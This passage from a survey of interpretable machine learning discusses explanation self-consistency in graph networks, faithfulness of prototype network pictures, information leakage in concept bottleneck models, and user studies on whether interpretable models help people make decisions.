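Some newer work corrects explanations after training. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, start from the observation that a self-explaining graph network often gives a different explanation when it runs again on its own explanation. They trace this to the way the network scores edges. The score of an edge depends partly on its surroundings, and the surroundings change when the network gives other edges less weight. They therefore lower the score of any edge that changes between the two runs:

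new score = max(0, (1 − ηΔ) · m)

Here m is the original score, Δ is the size of the change, and η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, an edge that scores 0.8 in the first run and 0.3 in the second gets a corrected score of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The correction needs no retraining and adds about 4% to 6% to the computation, and Tai and colleagues report that it consistently improves the explanations. However, it wouldn't detect the code in the film review, because a selector that sees only "the" will pick "the" again, making the explanation look perfectly stable.

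### Prototype scores and prototype pictures

In a prototype network, the similarity score and the picture beside it deserve different amounts of trust. ProtoPNet converts an image into a coarse grid of vectors. For each prototype, it finds the closest vector in the grid, at a squared distance d, and computes the similarity

s = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. It then multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results to score each class. So the similarity score really does enter the prediction.

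The picture comes from a separate drawing step. The original method stretches the grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the top 5% of values. This assumes that each corner of the grid describes the same corner of the photograph.

*Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) disproves that assumption with a tiny network. The input is a three-by-three image in which only the top left pixel is on. Each of the network's two layers copies values diagonally, down and to the right, and the second also shrinks the grid to two by two. The only active output cell is at the bottom right. Stretching the output grid to the size of the image would mark the bottom right, although the top left pixel caused the response. The example doesn't show how often the method fails in practice.

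Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, raise a related objection about the size of the box. In most of the networks designers had used for this purpose, every vector in the grid depends on every pixel of the photograph. Even for the network with the narrowest view in the original ProtoPNet experiments, each vector depended on about 70% of the image on average. A box covering 5% of the image may therefore leave out pixels that affected the score. The error may be small, since a vector may depend only slightly on distant pixels, but the design doesn't ensure that the box contains the pixels that mattered.

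Wolf and colleagues respond with a better way to draw the map. They estimate each pixel's Shapley value, which is the average change in the distance to the prototype when that pixel joins a set of others, taken over all possible sets. The values add up to the difference between the distance for the full image and the distance for a blank one. They also drop the logarithm, so that the class score is a simple sum of the distances. In a test that removed pixels in order of importance, their maps scored more than 1,000 times higher than ProtoPNet's. A ratio that large probably means the original maps scored close to zero, so it is a poor guide to the quality of the new ones.

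Some researchers call an explanation faithful if it satisfies a list of axioms, and Shapley values satisfy all of them. One axiom requires two models that always make the same predictions to have the same explanations. The same assumption led to the bank's two rule lists being wrongly rejected. Shapley values also depend on what replaces the missing pixels. An explanation that satisfies the axioms therefore still needs to be tested with an intervention that uses familiar inputs.

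Carmichael and colleagues change the network instead. They calculate exactly which pixels each vector can depend on, and choose designs that keep this region small. The displayed box is the whole region, so nothing outside it could have affected the match. This is a sounder guarantee than a better drawing method can give, although the region may still contain pixels that did not affect the match. The team reports accuracy competitive with other prototype networks.

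### Masking everything except the displayed patches

*This actually looks like that* (Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to eye scans and then tested the result. Its model, Proto-BagNet, detects drusen, fatty deposits under the retina. It combines prototypes with BagNet, so each vector depends only on a 33 by 33 pixel patch of a 496 by 496 pixel scan. The model has ten prototypes, five for healthy tissue and five for disease, and it averages the five best-matching patches for each.

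The researchers masked everything in the 498 test scans except those patches. The AUC was 0.9918, compared with 0.9916 for the complete scans, and the average outputs for healthy and diseased eyes barely changed. The patches cover at most 50 × 33², or 54,450, of the scan's 246,016 pixels, so the model did just as well with no more than about 22% of the image.

The model's design makes this result likely. A patch's score depends only on its own pixels, so masking the rest of the scan leaves the best matches untouched. The prediction could change only if a masked area matched a prototype better than those best matches. The experiment was still worth running because it could have revealed a software error or a strong response to the mask itself. An unchanged AUC doesn't prove that every prediction stayed the same.

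The researchers also hid the displayed patches. Hiding those that matched healthy prototypes raised the predicted probability of drusen in healthy eyes by 0.27 on average, and hiding those that matched disease prototypes lowered it in diseased eyes by 0.42. Both changes are in the direction the explanation implies. The researchers report no comparison with random patches of the same size, which would show how much of the change came from masking itself.

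Proto-BagNet gave clearer explanations than ProtoPNet but missed more diseased scans. It found 94.0% of the 248 in the test set, missing about 15, while ProtoPNet found 99.6% and missed one. Djoumessi and colleagues acknowledge that some of their choices improve interpretability but reduce accuracy, and suggest that the right balance depends on the clinic.

### Prototypes that the display leaves out

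An explanation that shows only the best matches can mislead, even if its pictures are accurate. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary penguin classifier that has five prototypes and multiplies each similarity score by a weight for each species.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, image A | Similarity, image B |
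|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Image A scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the classifier predicts "royal". If it displays only the best match, the explanation is that the bird has a royal penguin's beak. Image B has the same best match with the same score, but it gets 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the classifier would predict "emperor" and display the same explanation. Every number displayed is correct, but the user can't tell from the display why the classifier chose one species over the other.

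Soria and colleagues replace the fixed number of matches with a set of facts that guarantees the label. Their algorithm collects facts about how similar particular grid positions are to particular prototypes until no image that fits those facts could get a different label. The set explains a prototype network's prediction in the same way that a sufficient reason explains a decision tree's.

The algorithm doesn't have to list every similarity, because known distances limit what the others can be. Suppose one position in the grid is at distance 1 from the prototype of a royal's beak, and that prototype is at distance 10 from the prototype of an emperor's beak. The position must then be at least 9 away from the emperor prototype, which is too far for a close match. Other positions might still match the emperor prototype closely, so the algorithm also has to limit their possible matches before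 it can guarantee the label.

The guarantee covers only the computation from the grid of vectors onward. The listed matches are enough to produce the answer, but the pictures beside them may not show the pixels behind each match. Ensuring that they do requires either a network with a small receptive field, like Proto-BagNet's, or a method of drawing the pictures that has passed separate tests.

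## Whether named concepts carry only the meaning of their names

A concept bottleneck model provides explanations in words rather than pictures. For example, it might assign a number to each of the concepts "has wings", "has a hooked beak" and "has a yellow breast", then compute a bird's species from those numbers. A tester can change the numbers to confirm that the prediction depends on them, but this doesn't show that the number labelled "has wings" represents only wings.

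### Three ways to train the model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes models of the form f(g(x)), where g turns an image x into concept values and f turns those values into a label. In one application, g estimates features such as bone spurs from a knee X-ray, and f uses them to grade the arthritis. Because f receives only the concept values, all its information about the image has to come through them.

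- **Independent:** they train g to match the concept labels and, separately, train f on the true concepts. The parts are joined only when the model is in use.
- **Sequential:** they train g first, then train f on the values that g produces.
- **Joint:** they train both at once to minimise the task loss plus λ times the concept loss. The number λ sets how much an error about a concept counts against an error about the label.

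The paper reports that all three had task errors comparable to those of ordinary neural networks.

### One concept and two species

Suppose a jointly trained model has to tell apart two equally common bird species, A and B, and its only concept is "has wings". Both species have wings. The model outputs 0.91 for every A and 0.99 for every B. Both values round to "yes", so its concept accuracy is perfect. It then computes

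score for B = 100 × (has wings) − 95

which is −4 for A and +4 for B. The model names the right species every time, although wings can't distinguish them.

Changing the concept value moves the score by exactly the amount the formula implies. But a user who sees a large positive weight on "has wings" will think that the model recognises B by its wings, when the decimals actually encode the species.

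Joint training rewards this code. A common concept loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and for this code it averages about 0.05. If the model output 1 for both species, it would have to guess between them, at a task loss of ln 2, or 0.69. The code cuts the task loss to about 0.02, so it lowers the total loss unless λ, the weight on the concept loss, is above about 13. Even then, the model could move its outputs closer together, to 0.991 and 0.999, and give them a larger weight when predicting the species. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) sets λ to 0.01 for photographs of birds and to 1 for knee X-rays.

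The code also interferes with corrections. These models are supposed to let an expert overwrite a wrong concept value. Suppose a user looks at a bird of species A, confirms that it has wings and sets the value to 1. The score rises to 5 and the prediction changes from the correct A to B, even though the user's input was true and the model already had that concept right.

### The evidence from 2021

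Margeloiu and colleagues looked for this kind of code in models that grade arthritis. They trained each model on just one of ten medical concepts and compared it with a predictor that received the concept's true value. If the model's value for the concept contains only information about that concept, the model shouldn't do much better than this predictor. The table gives the grading error for two of the concepts and for all ten together.

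| Training | Concept 1 only | Concept 10 only | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

With concept 10 alone, the joint model had an error of 0.44, far below the 0.80 of a predictor given the concept's true value and almost as low as the joint model's error with all ten concepts. The independently trained models stayed close to the predictor given true values, though they did slightly better on six of the ten concepts. They could do better because g outputs fractions when the model is in use, even though f learned from true values.

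Margeloiu and colleagues also drew heat maps to see which pixels affected each concept. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. This is weaker evidence, because heat maps are themselves post-hoc explanations with a poor record in tests, and the team accepts that existing methods may not suit these models. The bird data also suggest a cause other than leakage. All training photographs of a species have the same concept labels, so a network can get the wing pattern right by recognising the species from the whole bird. Such a network would presumably output the usual pattern even for a bird whose wings were hidden. The concept's name would then be misleading even though its value held no information beyond what is in the labels.

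Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only scheme that meets the aims of these models. Under sequential training, concepts can still carry more than their names mean, even though g learns the concepts before f is trained on the labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They asked a sequentially trained model to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Neither the training data nor the test data contained any 4s or 5s. The true answer to both concepts was therefore always "no", which would not help the model do better than the 50% expected from guessing, but it got 69% right.

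It could do this because a concept probability reflects how far an image is from the boundary between "yes" and "no". A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, and so get a higher probability of being a 4. Two such probabilities describe a digit's shape well enough to help f tell odd digits from even ones. Nobody trained g to pass on this information, but the probabilities contained it, so f used it.

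Missing concepts make the problem worse. In another of their experiments, three independent facts were each true half the time, and the label was positive if at least two were true. A model given the true values of only two facts can reach an AUC of at most 0.875, because the label depends on the third fact whenever the first two disagree. A jointly trained model with concepts for only those two facts reached 0.999, because it had encoded the third fact in the values of those two concepts.

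Mahinpei and colleagues tried two remedies, and both failed. The first gave the model a spare, unnamed value to hold the missing fact, but the fact didn't reliably end up there, and the named values still contained information about one another. The second was concept whitening, which makes the concept values uncorrelated, but uncorrelated values can still share information. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, even though x determines x².

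A concept value can therefore predict the label well even when the concept itself doesn't. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from movement data. If the model's value for "increased tremors" strongly predicts the disease, that is not evidence that tremors themselves predict it.

### How to measure leakage

Researchers have since tried to put a number on leakage. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) define it as the information that the predicted concepts ĉ add about the label y for someone who already knows the true concepts c:

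I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the example with wings, knowing that a bird has wings leaves two equally likely species, which is one bit of uncertainty. The decimals remove that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit.

These entropies are unknown for real data, so Makonnen and colleagues estimate them by training two classifiers. One predicts the label from the true concepts, and the other from the true and predicted concepts together. The difference between their average losses is the estimated leakage. On artificial data with 30 controlled levels of leakage, the estimate generally rose and fell with the true amount. However, it also depended on the type of classifier and was sometimes negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. A tester should therefore treat a small positive result with caution.

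Two other scores from 2025 measure different kinds of leakage. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) concerns extra information about the label, and the interconcept leakage score (ICL) concerns extra information about other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines the two kinds as

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y) and I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

where Cᵢ is the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ is the model's value for it, Cⱼ is another concept and Y is the label. I(A; B) is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B.

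A measure that compares whole sets of concepts can miss leakage in a single concept, so a tester should also check each concept separately. Suppose the model with the "has wings" concept has a second concept, "has a red beak", which is true of species B and false of A. The true concepts now determine the species, so the model's outputs can't add any information about it, and Makonnen and colleagues' measure falls to zero. But if the model still outputs 0.91 and 0.99 for wings, that value still reveals both the species and the beak, and both of the other comparisons show one bit of leakage. A user reading the weight on "has wings" would be just as misled as before.

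CTL and ICL strongly predicted how models behaved when someone corrected their concepts. They also showed substantial leakage in concept embedding models, regardless of the training settings. These models represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number, which leaves much more room for other information.

### Predicting a concept is not the same as containing only that concept

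In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace leakage to the training objective, which requires each concept value to contain enough information to recover the concept but allows it to contain other information too. In the worst case, one concept value could encode the entire image and still fully meet this requirement.

They also find a problem with the way people correct concepts. Inside the model, a concept is usually an unbounded number z, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability between 0 and 1. Only an infinite z gives a probability of exactly 1, so developers commonly use the 95th percentile of z's values in the data for "yes" and the 5th for "no". These values are extreme, and in the wings model the 95th percentile belongs to species B, so entering "yes" in effect means entering "species B".

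Their remedy is a further training penalty that pushes z to be predictable from the true concept alone. For a yes-or-no concept, it pulls z towards 3 for yes and towards −3 for no, and training also adds random noise to z. In the wings model, probabilities of 0.91 and 0.99 correspond to z values of about 2.3 and 4.6. The penalty would pull both towards 3, a probability of about 0.95, and the noise would blur any small gap that remained. Almudévar and colleagues report that this makes the values easier to interpret and correct. But the penalty doesn't guarantee that no leakage remains, so a developer who uses it still has to measure leakage in the finished model.

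### The defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to prevent leakage is misguided, because real concept sets are almost always incomplete. Labelling concepts is expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need. If the set for an animal classifier lacks "has scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. The developer then has to let the model use other information or accept much lower accuracy.

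On this account, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means that the model keeps all the information about the label that the named concepts lack. Localisation means that a concept's contribution to the label stays in the part of the model that a user overwrites when correcting that concept. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds to the training loss the task loss computed with every named concept set to its true value.

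The main experiment uses photographs of 200 bird species and only 22 of the 112 available concepts. One model, trained independently, predicts the species from those 22 alone. The other also passes 500 unlabelled numbers to its final step, which can leak information beyond the concepts. This leaky model identified 73.31% of the birds, compared with 47.61% for the independent one. Its concept predictions were about as good, with an average AUC of 93.65% compared with 93.90%, and it responded better to corrections.

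Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same in both models, although the leaky model had 522 inputs. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45. Without the extra training term, the leaky model shared only 2.01 with the independent model. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the leaky model shouldn't count as interpretable if the independent one does. People who say that leakage makes models less interpretable often don't define "interpretable", and without a definition their claim can't be tested.

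This refutes some critics' claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, and it shows that concept accuracy doesn't have to drop. But Espinosa Zarlenga also reports that some leaky models hardly respond to corrections at all, so leakage is not always harmless.

The comparison of weights is much weaker evidence that the two models reason alike. It counts only the five largest weights, and 500 small ones can easily outweigh them. If five named concepts each add 2 points to a score and 500 unlabelled numbers each add 0.05, the named concepts contribute 10 points and the unlabelled numbers 25. The size of a weight also depends on the scale of its input, as it did when the bank switched from years to months. The gap in accuracy also means the leaky model was right about at least 49% of the photographs that the independent model got wrong, and its named concepts alone are unlikely to explain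 those successes.

The complaint can also be tested by giving someone the 22 concept values and their weights and asking which species the model will name. If a model computes the species from 22 rounded concepts and nothing else, those concepts fully account for its answer, even when the answer is wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga replies to this sort of objection that, when concepts are incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That reply confuses the model's prediction with the bird's actual species, which the concepts don't account for.

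For sorting holiday photographs, a partial explanation of an accurate model is surely worth more than a complete explanation of a poor one. This is less clear for a bank that has to tell an applicant why it refused them, because the reason might lie in the unlabelled numbers. In either case, the user needs to know that the explanation is partial and roughly how much it leaves out.

### Corrections that make predictions worse

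*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, shows that the two conditions for benign leakage aren't enough. It proves that correcting a concept can increase squared error by an arbitrarily large amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely.

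For example, suppose a model distinguishes hawks from pigeons, in equal numbers, by the concept "hooked beak", and misreads one beak in ten for each species. The model also has an unlabelled number that is 1 for the misread photographs and 0 for the others. Its final step has learned to reverse the beak reading whenever this number is 1, so the model always identifies the bird correctly. Now suppose the model misreads a hawk's beak as straight and a user corrects the reading. The unlabelled number is still 1, so the final step reverses the corrected reading and classifies the hawk as a pigeon. Correcting any misread beak makes the model misclassify the bird, even though both conditions hold exactly.

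Espinosa Zarlenga's extra training term would penalise this model, because it checks predictions after all concepts have been set to their true values, and this model has only one concept. In a model with fifty concepts, the term would check predictions only after all fifty had been corrected, and not after the first few. But users rarely correct every concept. Verghese and colleagues point out that a model may have hundreds, of which a user will correct only a few.

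They tested this on the bird photographs with 80 sets of 50 concepts. For each set, they trained leaky models and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With the extra training term, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average loss. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model at some point performed worse than with no corrections. They then added a second term that penalises any single correction that raises the loss. This reduced the share of such orders to 51.4%, and species accuracy stayed at about 78%.

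The figure of 91.2% sounds worse than it is because it counts any rise in the average loss, however small, and the largest rise averaged only 0.0054. But an average over many photographs can hide individual cases in which a correction did serious damage. All the models in the comparison had unlabelled numbers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from leakage. Verghese and colleagues note that correcting one concept but not a related one can worsen a model's predictions even when the concept set is complete. But they found more harm when the chosen concepts left more of the task unexplained, which suggests that leakage plays a part.

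The 2021 critics' central point still holds, because neither an exact final step nor accurate concepts show that a value carries only the meaning of its name. Their stronger claim, that leakage destroys what makes these models useful, doesn't hold in general, and neither does the claim that benign leakage makes corrections safe.

### How to test the names

The easiest test compares soft concept values, which keep their decimals, with rounded ones. The tester records the model's accuracy with soft values, then rounds every value to yes or no and trains a new final step on the rounded values. Feeding rounded values to the old final step is less informative, because it may never have been trained on such inputs. In the wings model, accuracy would drop from 100% to 50%. In the experiment with odd and even digits, the rounded concepts should always be "no", so accuracy would drop from 69% to 50%.

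Accuracy can drop after rounding even without leakage. A value of 0.6 may mean that the model is unsure because the wing is half hidden, and rounding removes that uncertainty. The tester can check by using only photographs in which the concept is obvious. If the decimals still predict the label there, they are unlikely to represent uncertainty. Leakage is also possible when accuracy doesn't drop, because eight yes-or-no values have 256 combinations, enough to give each of 200 species its own code. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless rounded concepts captured a surprising amount about the images. The tester should therefore also compare the rounded values with the true ones to see whether the errors follow a pattern that reveals the label.

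Corrections by hand test whether the model uses a concept as its name implies. Three kinds are worth trying.

- Confirm a concept that the model already has right. The prediction should hardly change. The wings model would fail at once, because confirming the wings turns every A into a B.
- Correct a mistake, first alone and then together with others, in several orders that real users might follow. The tester should report how many individual predictions get worse as well as the average effect.
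- Enter a deliberately false value, such as a straight beak for a hawk. If the species depends on the beak, the prediction should move towards straight-beaked birds.

Some concepts have to change together. The 112 bird concepts fall into 28 groups, such as wing colour, and a user who sets "red wings" to yes normally means that the other wing colours are wrong. Changing only that value would describe a bird with two wing colours, and a strange response from the model would prove little. The tester should also report what number stood for "yes", because using the 95th percentile can cause problems.

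A third test replaces the concepts with random ones. Some developers use a model trained on images and text, rather than hand labels, to score how well each photograph matches a phrase. In these systems, a tester can replace "hooked beak" and "yellow breast" with the same number of random words, such as "umbrella" and "Tuesday", retrain the final step and compare the accuracy. If 22 bird traits give 73% and several random sets give between 70% and 74%, the developer can't cite accuracy as evidence that the traits matter. Mahinpei and colleagues ran a similar control, using random dividing lines through the data as concepts. Soft values for these meaningless concepts still helped to predict the label, and the leakage grew as they added more concepts.

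Each set in this comparison must have the same number of concepts, since a longer list can carry more information whatever the words are. A result well above the random sets shows that the concept set as a whole is informative, but individual names still may not fit their values, so the corrections by hand are still needed.

Finally, developers should report how much the named concepts contribute to the prediction. When the last step is a sum, they can calculate how much of the winning label's lead over the runner-up comes from the named concepts and how much from the unlabelled numbers. If a model scores "heron" 6 points above "egret", and only 1 of those points comes from the named concepts, "long beak" may be a true but minor reason for the prediction. Positive and negative contributions can cancel, so developers should also replace the unlabelled numbers with those from other photographs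 and report how often the label stays the same.

A high share of predictions carried by named concepts is convincing only if it stays high after the concepts' values are rounded. The same applies to figures such as the 84% that Guide Labs reported for Steerling-8B's concept layer. The developer of the wings model could truthfully say that a named concept carries 100% of every prediction, but after rounding, that concept has the same value for both species and can't distinguish them.

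## Whether the model helps the people who use it

A model can show exactly how it reaches its predictions, using concepts that match their names, without helping people make better decisions. Its usefulness depends on the person, the task and how well that person would do without it, none of which the model's designer controls. The sleep apnea table helps a nurse who has to work out scores by hand. It adds nothing for a doctor who knows it by heart, and it can't alert either of them to a symptom it leaves out.

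No architecture can therefore guarantee that a model helps its users, so even people who would exempt a printed formula from faithfulness tests have reason to test whether it helps. Rudin argues that people can challenge a visible formula more easily, but this is partly a prediction about behaviour, which only an experiment can check. Just seven of the 43 respondents in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey had run a user study.

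### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

| Level | Participants and task | Example for a bank | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users, real task | Loan officers decide on applications with and without the explanation | The explanation helps these users with this task |
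| Human-grounded | Usually lay people, simplified task | Volunteers predict which invented applicants the model will accept | People can get this information from this kind of display |
| Functionally grounded | No people | Software counts the rules in the model | The model scores well on a stand-in for interpretability |

The first level gives the strongest evidence but costs the most, because experts' time is expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the model's explanation with one written by a person, such as a senior loan officer's reasons for a decision. The model's explanation might help more than no explanation but less than one from a colleague.

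At the second level they suggest three tasks. Participants can choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. The first task measures only plausibility. The second comes close to testing interpretability as Barbiero and colleagues define it, and the third matters to a refused applicant who wants to know what to do next.

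They argue that the third level is appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the stand-in works well. Researchers often skip those experiments, declare that rule lists are interpretable, and look for the shortest accurate list. Counting rules also doesn't show whether a model with few features is easier to understand than one with few prototypes.

People find some models that are interpretable by design easier to use than others. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018) describes an experiment that compared decision sets, which are groups of independent if-then rules, with ordered lists of rules. People understood the decision sets more accurately and quickly, probably because each rule in a set can be read on its own, whereas someone reading an ordered list, such as the Florida arrest list, has to rule out every earlier line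 before relying on a later one.

### Four experiments with apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether visible, simple models help people in the ways that designers expect. They ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model, which used either two or eight features and had its coefficients either shown or hidden. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of the test apartments, so differences in behaviour came almost entirely from the display.

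The two-feature model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model prices a one-bathroom apartment of 925 square feet at $1,015,000. The researchers also included apartments that exposed a flaw in the model. One had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model priced it at $1,516,000, including $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms.

In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. Another group estimated prices without a model. The second experiment repeated the first with prices closer to the American average. The table gives each difference as a number of standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics and group sizes. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

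| Outcome | Comparison | Experiment 1 (1,250 people) | Experiment 2 (750 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | Visible two-feature model against the other three displays | 0.88 lower | 0.98 lower |
| Distance from the model's prediction, ordinary apartments | Visible two-feature model against hidden eight-feature model | 0.06, not significant | 0.06, not significant |
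| Distance from the model's prediction, three-bathroom apartment | Visible models against hidden models | 0.19 less | 0.34 less |
| Error in estimating the price, ordinary apartments | Any model against no model | 1.08 lower | 0.96 lower |

The small visible model was much easier to predict, but people didn't follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. People estimated the prices of these apartments much more accurately with a model than without one, but seeing inside the model brought no measurable further gain. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't.

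Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The third experiment fits that explanation. Participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its coefficients were no worse at correcting its mistakes than those who didn't. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices, by about 0.37 and 0.35 standard deviations on two apartments. With the warning, the first difference vanished and the second fell to about 0.16, which was not significant. The warning clearly helped, but the experiment was too small to show that it eliminated the problem on the second apartment.

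People did worst with the eight-feature model when they could see its coefficients. They predicted its output less accurately than with any other display, strayed furthest from its predictions on ordinary apartments and made the largest pricing errors. They would have done better without the coefficients, even though the display described the linear model exactly. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but they found the same pattern in the first two experiments.

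These results come from lay people using one kind of model for one task. The finding about mistakes also rests on very few apartments, all with too many bathrooms, and the ones that showed a difference were invented. Estate agents might have noticed the problem at once. The researchers found it by reading the formula and seeing how much an extra bathroom added to the predicted price. Visible coefficients therefore helped experts looking for the model's weaknesses, even though they hindered lay people pricing apartments.

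### Prototypes and heat maps in one test

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) used the same human tests to evaluate three image classifiers that are interpretable by design (BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree) and GradCAM, a post-hoc method that draws a heat map for an ordinary network. The researchers ran 19 studies with 50 people each, mostly on photographs of birds. They hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

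In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and picked the correct one, with a 25% chance of guessing right.

| Result on bird photographs | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correct predictions to be correct | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
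| Judged wrong predictions to be correct | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the right answer of four, when the model was correct | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for a claim one has already heard.

The methods rank differently on the two tasks. GradCAM was clearly best on the distinction task, where people compared four explanations. When people saw only one explanation, they accepted correct predictions more often than wrong ones by 5 percentage points with GradCAM, 18 with BagNet and 20 with ProtoPNet. A doctor who is given a single diagnosis also sees only one explanation, so the distinction task alone would be a poor guide to which method she should use. The comparison is rough because each method had its own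 screens and instructions.

People may learn little from an explanation even when it is faithful to the model, as BagNet's result on another task shows. BagNet predicts the class whose heat map has the highest total, so participants could find its prediction by choosing the reddest of four maps. They identified the prediction 50.4% of the time when the model was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong, because they couldn't see the differences between maps that determined it.

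People's ratings of how similar two patches looked also had little or no correlation with the prototype networks' similarity scores. The correlation was 0.06 for ProtoTree and not significant for ProtoPNet. Someone may therefore reject a match that the network scored high or accept one that it scored low. Participants scored 86.5% on questions about a simple decision tree, so they did understand how trees work.

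The tests also used simplified displays. A full ProtoPNet explanation contains ten prototypes with their heat maps, scores and weights, and the ProtoTree model has 511 decision nodes. Pilot participants found the full tree overwhelming, so the researchers showed participants most of the path and asked them to make only the last two decisions. This was sensible, but it meant that participants never judged the full explanations that the claim of interpretability by design depends on.

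*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), a later human study of prototype networks, criticises some of these choices. It objects that people are unreliable when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale, and that a single prototype may mean nothing to them by itself. It also objects that Kim and colleagues hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, unlike many of the networks. The objection about scores is reasonable, because in the penguin example the best match alone couldn't explain the prediction. But if participants see the scores and weights, they can add them up without looking at the pictures, so a tester should run the study both with and without the numbers.

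The experiment also had no comparison group without explanations, and better screens wouldn't fix that. Kim and colleagues hid the species names, so such a group would have had no basis for its answers, and they compared each result with guessing instead. Their results show what people can get from an explanation, but not whether it improves decisions for someone who already sees the image and a named prediction.

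### A fair comparison with a black box

Neither set of experiments shows whether an organisation should choose a model that is interpretable by design or a black box with post-hoc explanations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues provided no explanations with their hidden models, and Kim and colleagues had no group that saw predictions alone. Garouani and colleagues describe a study that found that interpretable models were no more explainable than black boxes and that the value of an explanation depended heavily on the user's task. It also found that extra information about a model doesn't necessarily make it easier to explain.

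In a 2025 experiment, Rosenberger and colleagues gave 108 people additive models to interpret and adapted the models to individual users in one group. Users' needs differed, but adapting the models had no significant effect on the quality of the insights people drew from them. All the participants had additive models, so the experiment doesn't compare them with black boxes. The paper also cites reviews from 2022 and 2024, which concluded that gains in task performance in earlier experiments couldn't be attributed to the explanations.

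*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compares three styles of explanation for predictions about business processes. People agreed with the model more after seeing counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the prediction. This happened even in the group where perceived accuracy was low (average agreement rose from 3.16 to 3.48). After seeing feature-importance explanations, people agreed with the model less but grew more confident in their decisions. Agreement and confidence can therefore move in opposite directions, and neither measures whether decisions improved.

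A fair comparison trains both models on the same data and randomly assigns people from the same pool to groups that do the same task. Each model needs a group that sees only its predictions and a group that sees a misleading explanation. The invented figures below show why.

| What loan officers see | Correct decisions, model interpretable by design | Correct decisions, black box |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 77% | 79% |
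| Prediction and its real explanation | 80% | 80% |
| Prediction and a misleading explanation | 75% | 80% |

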